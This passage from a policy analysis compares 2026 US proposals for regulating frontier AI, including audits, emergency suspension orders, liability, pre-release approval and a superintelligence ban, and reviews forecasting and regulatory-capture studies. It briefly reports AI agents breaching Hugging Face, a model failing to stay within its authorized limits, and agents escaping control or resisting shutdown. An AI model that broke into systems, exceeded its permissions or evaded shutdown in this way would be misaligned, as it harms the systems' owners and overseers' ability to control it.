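For very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" also judges whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough. The process would run as follows:

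1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those corrections are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the opinion and the key findings to the Under Secretary and publishes a redacted version of the report.

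The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time. A verifier that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

Supporters of licensed verifiers argue that a developer assessing its own safety has a reason to be lenient, that government has too few specialists to do all the assessments, and that testing methods change faster than Congress can amend a law. They conclude that Congress should set the goal and let licensed experts work out how to test for it. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for not "baking detailed technical standards into law". Fathom, which organized the Ashby Workshops, supports the bill for similar reasons. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes".

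Competition could also reward leniency, because developers would choose their own verifiers. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to fail the safety standard, unless the verifier identified the problem and the developer ignored adequate advice. But the bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct, so victims could not sue a verifier for carelessness. There may also not be enough qualified, independent organizations that apply. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report on this every year.

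Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could put trade secrets at risk. The July bill lets developers impose confidentiality and security rules on auditors and verifiers, which addresses much of this objection.

A more serious weakness is that the bill does little to a company that receives a bad opinion. A very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying a verifier access, missing a filing deadline or misrepresenting facts in a filing. But the bill sets no fine for failing the safety standard itself and does not forbid releasing a model whose safeguards the verifier considers inadequate. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and these might close the gap. If they don't, officials would have to rely on bad publicity or an emergency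 order.

### The power to suspend development

Under the bill, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that is "present or impending". Unlike the rules on licensed verifiers, this power would apply to frontier developers of every size.

The secretary would begin with a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after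 making a new finding of imminent risk.

Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. An order also covers later models trained substantially on the suspended model's outputs, so a company could not transfer the dangerous ability to a new model and release that instead.

These time limits protect companies better than the AI Kill Switch Act does, which sets no expiry date. But until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company could therefore lose 45 days of business before a judge considered the evidence, which could ruin a small developer.

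The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes this section as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This restriction would stop a president from improvising a ban under another law. It could also conflict with the shutdown power that the Kill Switch Act would give to Homeland Security, unless Congress wrote an express exception.

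### What changed after the June draft

The sponsors changed more than the incident definitions between the U.S. House of Representatives draft of June and the bill they introduced seven weeks later:

- **Coverage.** Besides adding AI spending to the revenue test for larger developers, the July bill removes the minimum revenue for the lowest tier and creates the "very large" tier.
- **Audits.** In June, a licensed verifier would have checked both whether a developer complied with the law and whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill gives the compliance check to an ordinary auditor and reserves the licensed verifiers for very large developers.
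- **Oversight.** The director of CAISI would have licensed the verifiers under the June draft. The July bill gives this job to the new Under Secretary.
- **Emergency power.** The June draft had no section on emergency orders.
- **Whistleblowers.** The June draft had a section protecting AI whistleblowers from retaliation, which the July bill leaves out.

The new emergency power expands government authority the most. Losing whistleblower protection could weaken that power, since an employee may be the first to know that an order is needed.

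Bringing in licensed verifiers would also take time. A very large developer would have a year to hire one after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to do the work. If officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the deadline would fall about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if licensing was slow.

The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action in early September. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan's rewrite would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

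### Liability and a duty of care

Liability rules let the victims of an accident sue the company responsible. Crowell & Moring describe two bills that would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents: the AI Agent Accountability Act, by Hawley and Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act.

The economic case for liability assumes that a developer knows better than an official which precautions are available. If the developer has to pay for any damage its model does, it will take every precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so a developer that would have to pay in full should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. Liability also lets judges decide what counts as reasonable care for a new technology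 without waiting for Congress.

But if the company is worth only $1 billion, it can't lose more than that. The same risk then costs it an expected $10 million, so it has little financial reason to spend $50 million on prevention. Liability therefore works best for harms a company can afford to pay for, and worst for catastrophes. Compulsory insurance could help, but insurers would struggle to price a kind of disaster that has never happened.

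Three senators have discussed a proposal that would apply before anyone is harmed. They are Republicans Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and John Thune, the majority leader, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to WLRN, they were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that developers would have a "duty of care". The secretary of commerce could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable.

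*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a further power to keep unsafe models off the market. Reuters reported that the negotiators were considering a role for federal courts and had not decided how much power the government would have. Depending on what they decide, the proposal falls somewhere between independent audits and approval before release. Thune said Congress could act "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Klobuchar wants developers "to work with government experts to verify and test models".

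*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. They were still negotiating in mid-September, and Crowell & Moring's November 18 account of frontier safety bills doesn't mention it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, declined to endorse the proposal because he thought much of it concerned reporting after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he told Reuters. This criticism fits the proposal's disclosure rules better than its duty of care or government audits, which could both apply before anything went wrong.

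Warner has his own bill with two other Democrats, Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Andy Kim of New Jersey, which PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner said the only thing Congress could pass in the short term was "a set of safety protocols", and suggested British protocols as a model. He has separately proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models. His position is therefore close to the three negotiators' position, with more emphasis on standards that apply in advance.

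On October 1, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked Warner's AI safety bill, apparently this one, in the Senate. One senator's objection is enough to stop a bill that its sponsor tries to pass by unanimous consent, so the objection does not show that most Republicans would vote against it. Warner may have more influence from January, when he could become chairman of the Intelligence Committee.

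### Approval before release

Under an approval system, a developer can't release a model until officials have examined it and agreed. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed something close to this in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing program in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers whose systems cross a threshold of computing power would have to submit them for testing before putting them on the market. This would amount to approval only if officials could refuse a release after seeing the results. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

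Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants to intervene earlier. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (designing more capable successors) until federal guardrails are in place. Crowell & Moring report that it would also impose criminal penalties on company employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards. Companies that deployed models which destroyed civilian populations would be guilty of "crimes against humanity". Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, proposes an independent AI safety agency.

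The argument for approval is that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and fines or lawsuits come too late. A company in a close race also tends to resolve its doubts in favor of release. Someone without a commercial interest should therefore decide before the model is released.

The main difficulty with requiring government approval for AI models is finding people who can make the decision well. An agency with as little funding as CAISI could hold up useful models for months. Large companies could withstand such delays more easily than small ones, so approval might reduce competition. Supporters could reply that a law can limit approval to a few of the most capable models and give officials a deadline. This would reduce the burden, but if the agency had too few staff to meet the deadline, its review could become a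 formality.

Approval at release, like the review under Trump's June order, would come too late to prevent accidents during development. Khanna's plan would avoid this problem by restricting dangerous models themselves, but it would face the measurement problem that Field and colleagues' interviewees raised.

### A ban on superintelligence

On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban AI systems that surpass human abilities. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The two introduced the bill in both chambers that month, with Khanna as a co-sponsor, according to Crowell & Moring's November survey.

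The bill summarized in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution.

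Casar said that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors' case for a ban can be set out in four premises:

1. The leaders of AI companies admit that they do not fully understand their systems and are losing control of them.
2. A system more capable than people could, if it escaped control, take power from humanity permanently.
3. Nobody can show in advance that such a system would stay under control.
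4. Competition prevents any one company from stopping alone.

If all four premises are true, only governments can prevent the danger, and they have to act before anyone builds such a system. Warner rejects the second premise, at least in its most extreme form: "This talk about human extinction is over the top." The first premise also needs care, because losing control of agents during a test is much less serious than losing control of a superintelligence.

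Even if the premises are true, they support a ban only until someone can demonstrate control. An earlier bill from Sen. Sanders's office, for a moratorium on building AI data centers, quotes a more limited demand from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI. They and others called for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. The permanent ban also requires the premise that no future evidence could justify lifting it.

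Another problem is that the definition leaves the ban's scope unclear. Under the sponsors' summary, the ban covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president said it might qualify as AGI, so the ban could apply to a model already on the market. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The agents that breached Hugging Face might already count as superintelligent if meeting any one of these criteria were enough, but the ban would cover far fewer systems if all were required.

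An American ban would not bind developers in China or elsewhere. Sanders and Casar propose to deal with this through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. If those efforts failed, the United States would have given up its own development without preventing the danger.

### An example: a model that can break into networks

The table covers a hypothetical developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold. Shortly before release, the company's tests show that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. The company has not signed the White House Accord and has spent $1.2 billion on AI development over three years. The table assumes that each proposal is law in the form described above.

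| Position | What the company would have to do before release | Could it release the model on schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing, because it did not sign | Yes |
| Transparency, as in California | Follow its own risk plan; publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of release | Yes, if its plan allows it |
| FRONTIER Act | The same, plus registration and an annual compliance audit | Yes, unless its plan forbids it or the secretary of commerce suspends the model |
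| Liability bills | Nothing, but victims of a later attack could sue | Yes, at its own financial risk |
| Cruz–Klobuchar–Thune proposal | Prove that its precautions are reasonable, if asked; admit government auditors | Yes, unless the government blocks the release, perhaps through a court |
| Warner's approach | Meet federal safety protocols | Depends on the protocols |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit the model to the Energy Department for testing | Not before the tests |
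| Khanna's plan | Nothing specific to hacking; keep the model off the market if it can also improve itself | Depends on that ability |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Stop advanced development until the new agency is ready, then remove the dangerous ability under its supervision | No |

The FRONTIER Act would require little of this company. At $600 million a year, its revenue over three years would be $1.8 billion, far below the $5 billion threshold for the top tier, so no licensed verifier would judge whether its safeguards were adequate. If it had spent only $900 million on AI development, it would also be exempt from the risk plan and the annual audit. Under the June draft, its revenue alone would have made it a large developer.

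Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, defends the tiers as a way to spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", Ripon Advance reports. This is a good reason to exempt a company whose models are harmless, but a poor reason to exempt one that has just found a dangerous ability, because an attack does the same damage whatever the developer's size.

The company also would not have to tell officials about its discovery right away. A dangerous ability is not in itself a "critical safety incident", so the 72-hour deadline would not apply. The company's quarterly summary of risks from internal use might arrive after the release, and its public report on the model is due only on the day of release. The secretary of commerce could suspend the model, but only after learning about it. A careful company could volunteer for the government review that Trump's June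 order set up. Congress could close the gap by requiring developers, whatever their revenue, to notify the Under Secretary before they release any model that crosses a danger threshold.

### Where support is widest

Disclosure and outside auditing have the broadest support. Six of the leading companies accepted outside auditors in the White House Accord, and the coalition behind the ARI letter wants compulsory independent audits. The FRONTIER Act, which would require both disclosure and audits, began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to Rep. Obernolte's office (2026). The expert surveys from 2023 and 2024 also found strong support for third-party audits.

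These groups differ on what an auditor should do. The accord's auditor would assess whether a company's own controls work. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary auditor would check whether a company follows its plan, while a licensed verifier would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The Senate negotiators were considering government auditors who test the products themselves. A company could accept the first kind of audit and oppose the last, and both it and its opponents could still say they support independent auditing.

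Approval has much less support. Gizmodo found that a draft of Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licensing even before he weakened the order. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should not rush AI legislation. Trump suggested that existing laws were adequate and that he might not sign a new one. Hawley, a Republican, supports compulsory testing in his bill, but he has few visible allies in his party.

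Liability has drawn somewhat more Republican interest, since Cruz and Thune were at least willing to discuss a duty of care. The ban has the narrowest support, and its best-known sponsors are an independent and two Democrats. Sponsorship is only a rough measure of support, because members often vote for bills they did not sponsor.

Stronger government powers do not always have less support, however. The power to suspend a model's development is among the strongest on the list, yet a bill with sponsors from both parties includes it but not routine approval. An emergency order would affect one company at a time, require a finding of imminent danger and expire unless the secretary renewed it. An approval system would affect every covered release, including those from companies that had done nothing wrong.

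## Do the disagreements rest on facts, values or interests?

After reading the same account of the Hugging Face breach, one person may conclude that Congress should ban superintelligence and another that companies should police themselves. They may expect different things from AI, care about different harms or trust different institutions, and one of them may also have money at stake. The reason they disagree matters because better evidence can narrow a disagreement about facts, but it may do little to resolve a disagreement about values or to persuade a company that stands to lose from a rule.

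### Forecasts of catastrophe

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a project that tried to trace the dispute to facts. It recruited 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven were skeptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with strong records of predicting world events. The other eleven were specialists concerned about the risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* is the full report, and the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes it.

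For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table gives each camp's median forecasts.

| Forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
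| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction, a halved population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The debate itself changed few minds. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to policymakers and the public starting to notice AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each camp could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

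The most useful question for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar testing group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics would become more worried if it did, and the concerned camp would be reassured if it did not. Yet for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average. Most of the other useful questions mattered to only one camp. For the concerned participants, one such question was whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The skeptics cared more about whether lethal technologies would appear or AI would make harmful attempts to gain power.

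The camps also started from different assumptions. Skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and expected a more intelligent AI to be similarly dangerous to people. These assumptions are claims about the world, so the dispute is still factual, but no test due by 2030 would settle it.

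With only 22 participants, the project can't show how common either view is. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, and members of the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants, who may have been unusually worried even for specialists. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), a journal version, mentions "the limits of adversarial collaboration" in its subtitle. The forecasts also predate the Hugging Face breach, which is closer than anything available in 2023 to the real-world demonstration skeptics wanted. But agents breaking into another company's systems is not the same as agents copying themselves and resisting shutdown.

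### When AGI will arrive

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts and superforecasters when they expected AGI. Its paper *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

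The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. On the same assumption, the experts' median forecast gave a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2039. Combined with the 80%, that implies roughly a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years, so even this seemingly slow forecast gives legislators some reason to prepare.

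The question is about what panelists will agree on, which is not quite the same as when AGI will exist. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error involving this kind of framing, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, its post launching the panel.

Other forecasters expect major changes much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company reaches that milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a much narrower milestone than the panel's AGI, so the two dates don't directly conflict. The panel may also be too cautious about software. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, 80% of the time, tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours.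 METR measured 3.1 hours for one model on May 8, before the survey closed.

How soon very capable AI arrives affects how urgently Congress should act, but differences over timing explain less of the disagreement about catastrophe than one might expect. In 2023 both camps thought very capable AI was likely this century, and the institute found that progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux. The camps disagreed more about what would happen after very capable AI arrived.

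### Findings that would change a policy view

Whether a disputed probability matters depends on how burdensome the proposed measure is. Suppose a law would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by a tenth. If the risk is 0.12%, the law lowers it by 0.012 percentage points, equivalent on average to saving 960,000 of the world's 8 billion people. If the risk is 20%, the equivalent is 160 million lives. Either reduction would justify a cheap measure such as incident reporting, if the measure achieved it. A ban on advanced AI would also give up medical and economic benefits, so the case for it depends far more on which probability is right.

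One skeptic in the 2023 project thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. This helps explain why people with very different forecasts can support the same law. But the skeptics' median forecast was 0.12%, and someone who accepts that figure might reasonably favor a different response.

A single probability can also hide how little its author knows. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. CSET considers this kind of ignorance the main uncertainty about AI risk and recommends methods for giving both the lowest and highest probability. A legislator could then see whether two experts disagree about the evidence or have made different guesses where evidence is missing.

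Some findings should change views about particular measures without settling how dangerous AI is. If outside auditors repeatedly found serious faults that companies had missed, the case for compulsory audits would be stronger, even for someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely. The case would be weaker if audits delayed releases by months and found almost nothing. Evidence could also show whether companies keep their voluntary promises, or whether a government office can finish its reviews on time.

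Expecting AGI sooner should not change the mind of an advocate who wants bias audits of hiring systems already in use. A reliable way to keep superintelligence under control would undermine the case for a temporary ban, but someone who thinks humanity should never build it would still object.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical treaty that caps the computing power used to train models. Governments would need a rule for raising the cap once AI had become safer, and they might ask a council of experts to decide. Finke points out that a government could still reject the council's verdict, because it might worry more than the experts about mass unemployment and less about uncontrollable AI, or accept more risk overall. A precise test would make the decision easier to verify, but companies would then work hard to pass it whether or not they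 had made AI safer. The arms-control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed offer little help, because none includes conditions for ending the whole treaty.

### Disputes over values

Even if everyone agreed that AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, some people would still give priority to reducing discrimination that is happening now and others to preventing the catastrophe, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

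The conflict between the Ethics and Alignment camps is about resources as well as values. According to Bristow and colleagues, Ethics researchers complain that attention to extinction takes money and political effort away from people whom AI systems already harm. Some who raised those harms had trouble attracting funding, and some suffered professionally. Alignment researchers answer that dealing only with current harms could be futile if AI goes on to cause a catastrophe. Whether work on one problem takes resources from the other is a factual question, and the answer may depend on the policy. A small testing office has to choose which dangers to study first, but an incident-reporting law can cover several kinds of harm.

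Some concerns fit neither camp. *Brainrot: Deskilling and Addiction are Overlooked AI Risks* (2026) compares prioritizing AI risks to medical triage. It connects current safety priorities with company-led initiatives and technical research. If that is right, interests influence which values get attention before legislators draft a bill.

People who stress innovation and people who stress precaution disagree about who should have to prove their case. The first group wants officials to demonstrate a danger before they restrict a product, while the second wants the developer to demonstrate safety before release. Officials may allow a preventable disaster if they wait too long, or delay a medical discovery if they act too early. The argument for precaution is stronger than the argument for innovation when a mistake is irreversible, as with published model weights, and weaker when a company can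 correct a fault quickly and the delay would itself hurt people.

The disagreements also reflect different expectations about AI's benefits. In the 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. A citizen who favors strict rules may therefore value innovation as much as an AI researcher does but expect less good to come from it.

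Disagreements about whom to trust also mix facts and values. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central government regulator, partly because regulated companies tend to shape rules to suit their business. Ethics and Alignment researchers tend to distrust the companies. These judgments can be checked against the records of agencies and companies. But a person who fears state power in principle may prefer a careless company to a competent government censor, because customers can leave the company.

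Because these questions are partly independent, people combine their answers in many ways. Someone who fears uncontrollable AI and distrusts government might support licensed private verifiers, while someone who thinks AI is overhyped and distrusts companies might prefer strict liability. Bristow and colleagues therefore describe views on AI as plural. They warn that sorting everyone into two opposing groups leaves fewer "surprising validators", people who can make an argument credible to those who would normally reject it. A bill that needs votes from both parties depends on such people.

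A person's job can also affect what kind of regulation they want. In *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026) analyzed survey answers from more than 190 organizations and individuals in France, Germany and Switzerland. They distinguished generalists, who work across several policy fields, from specialists, who work mostly in one. Generalists, such as trade unions and public interest groups, were more likely to favor a single set of AI rules for all sectors, while specialists, such as professional associations and government departments, leaned toward separate rules for each. Support for bringing one's own field under broad AI rules was markedly lower in fields with many specialists, such as health.

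Trein and colleagues call this evidence "indicative", and it concerns how broad the rules should be, not how strict. It also fits more than one explanation. A health official may know about medical risks that a general law would miss, or may want to protect the department's authority. Members of Congress who fight over which committee handles AI could also have either kind of reason.

### Why AI companies ask for regulation

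Several leaders of AI companies asked for regulation in 2026, even though the companies' financial interests ought to make them oppose it. On September 9, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to slow down and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

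Some staff have gone further than their employers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested. His willingness to give up money is good evidence that he was sincere, though it doesn't show that he was right.

Other companies see less need for restraint. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in mid-September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns. In August, when Meta released a model with downloadable weights, he asked for lower American barriers to such models. Andreessen Horowitz objected to complex compliance regimes in its 2025 comments to the White House. Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord, but it sells the chips that developers use for training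 and would lose sales if they trained fewer models. Data centers brought in $89 billion of its $96.2 billion revenue in the quarter to late July, according to Fortune.

These positions broadly follow each company's business. Meta gives away some model weights and could not withdraw them if a government ordered it to. Investors in small companies fear fixed costs that a large developer could easily pay. OpenAI was facing a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face breach when it asked for mandatory rules, so it had a reason to look cooperative. But this match does not prove that the companies' interests caused their positions. People who fear advanced AI may also choose to work at a company that shares their concern.

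A company can have a selfish reason to want a rule that protects the public. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to spend three months testing a model before release. If both test, each earns $9 billion. If neither does, accidents reduce each company's earnings to $8 billion. If only one tests, it earns $5 billion and its faster rival earns $11 billion. Each company does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both end up with $8 billion. A law that requires both to test would earn each another $1 billion and give the public safer models.

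Anthropic's behavior is consistent with this reasoning. In February 2026, according to Semafor, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. Seven months later its chief executive asked the whole industry to coordinate. A company worried about being overtaken would act this way, but so would one that wanted credit for caution without bearing the burden alone.

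Big companies would also support a rule that helped them but did little for the public. If every developer had to buy a $50 million assessment that found few faults, a large company could easily afford it, but the expense might keep a new competitor out of the market.

### The capture argument

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes its own regulation to serve its interests. Birhane, Angius and colleagues argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) that it is so widespread in AI that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months, discussed news reports and listed 27 "mechanisms" that enable capture. These include lobbying, private meetings, officials moving into industry jobs, funding research, playing down risks, and "ethics washing", or posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action.

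The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection the experts had assembled. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapped on 44 and had nothing in common on 35. They then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels.

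They counted 249 instances, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters reports. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. Disregard for existing laws appeared in 17% of the articles and self-serving interpretations of the law in 14%. Almost half the articles included an argument used to justify industry influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

Birhane and colleagues document a wide range of tactics, but they say they did not measure the extent of capture or its effect on regulation. Their counts also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that the experts had collected and 3% of those from Reuters. Some of the mechanisms are also far from what most people understand as capture. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, has not thereby shaped a regulation. The study also counts lobbying as a mechanism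 whether a company wants a stricter law or a weaker one.

The definition of capture also matters here. Birhane and colleagues cite one scholar's definition, in which agencies consistently adopt policies that regulated companies favor. By that standard, the testing law in the example above could count as capture, even though it benefits both companies and the public. They also cite definitions that require industry to benefit instead of the public, or at the public's expense. Capture in this narrower sense is harder to prove, but these definitions describe the actual harm.

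*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies might be capturing regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. In 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals concerning AI, businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research. Trade associations, which often speak for businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, so some companies may leave the detailed arguments to their associations.

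Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little evidence of this kind of capture. They note that AI companies have much greater advantages in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. A count of citations can't show whether officials changed a rule in response. Still, the result weakens the claim that companies dominate every channel. It is also hard to reconcile with companies' calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which Tran and colleagues suspect may be a way to delay regulation.

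People draw opposite lessons from the danger of capture. Birhane and colleagues want stronger public oversight, with more independent audits and disclosure of conflicts of interest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty laws meant to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, because companies know far more than regulators about this fast-changing technology. Declining to regulate would not remove the danger, since private verifiers could also be captured and, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes, large technology companies have often exploited existing regulations instead of seeking new ones.

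### Evidence that would separate good rules from capture

A company's motives don't determine whether a rule is good. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's argument that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator. Showing capture requires evidence that the company changed the rule and that the public was worse off as a result.

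The specific rules a company asks for are better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law modeled on state ones might not have required reports of breaches by OpenAI's own agents. Self-interest would be a less plausible explanation for the company's position if it supported reporting rules that did cover those breaches, and a more plausible one if it campaigned publicly for national rules while privately asking legislators to narrow them. Political donations could provide similar evidence. Birhane and colleagues name Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, among the founders of a political fund for "industry-friendly policies".

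It also helps to see who would pay to comply with a law. The FRONTIER Act places its heaviest duties only on the largest developers, so it is a poor tool for keeping small competitors out. A law that made every developer pay for the same expensive assessment would deserve more suspicion on that score. Specialists without a financial stake could judge whether such an assessment finds enough faults to justify its price.

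Costly actions are better evidence of motives than statements are, though they can be ambiguous too. OpenAI gave up revenue when it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. It may have acted out of concern for the public, or because another breach would have brought lawsuits and stricter laws.

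The strongest evidence would come from a text's drafting history. The published versions of the FRONTIER Act, for example, don't show who wanted its sponsors to drop the reporting duty for safeguard failures and the section protecting whistleblowers, but meeting records and marked-up drafts might. If developers had asked for the cuts and legislators had no independent reason to make them, that would be good evidence of capture. If the officials who would receive the reports had said they could not handle so many, dropping the reporting duty would look more like an ordinary compromise.

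## Should states or Congress make the rules?

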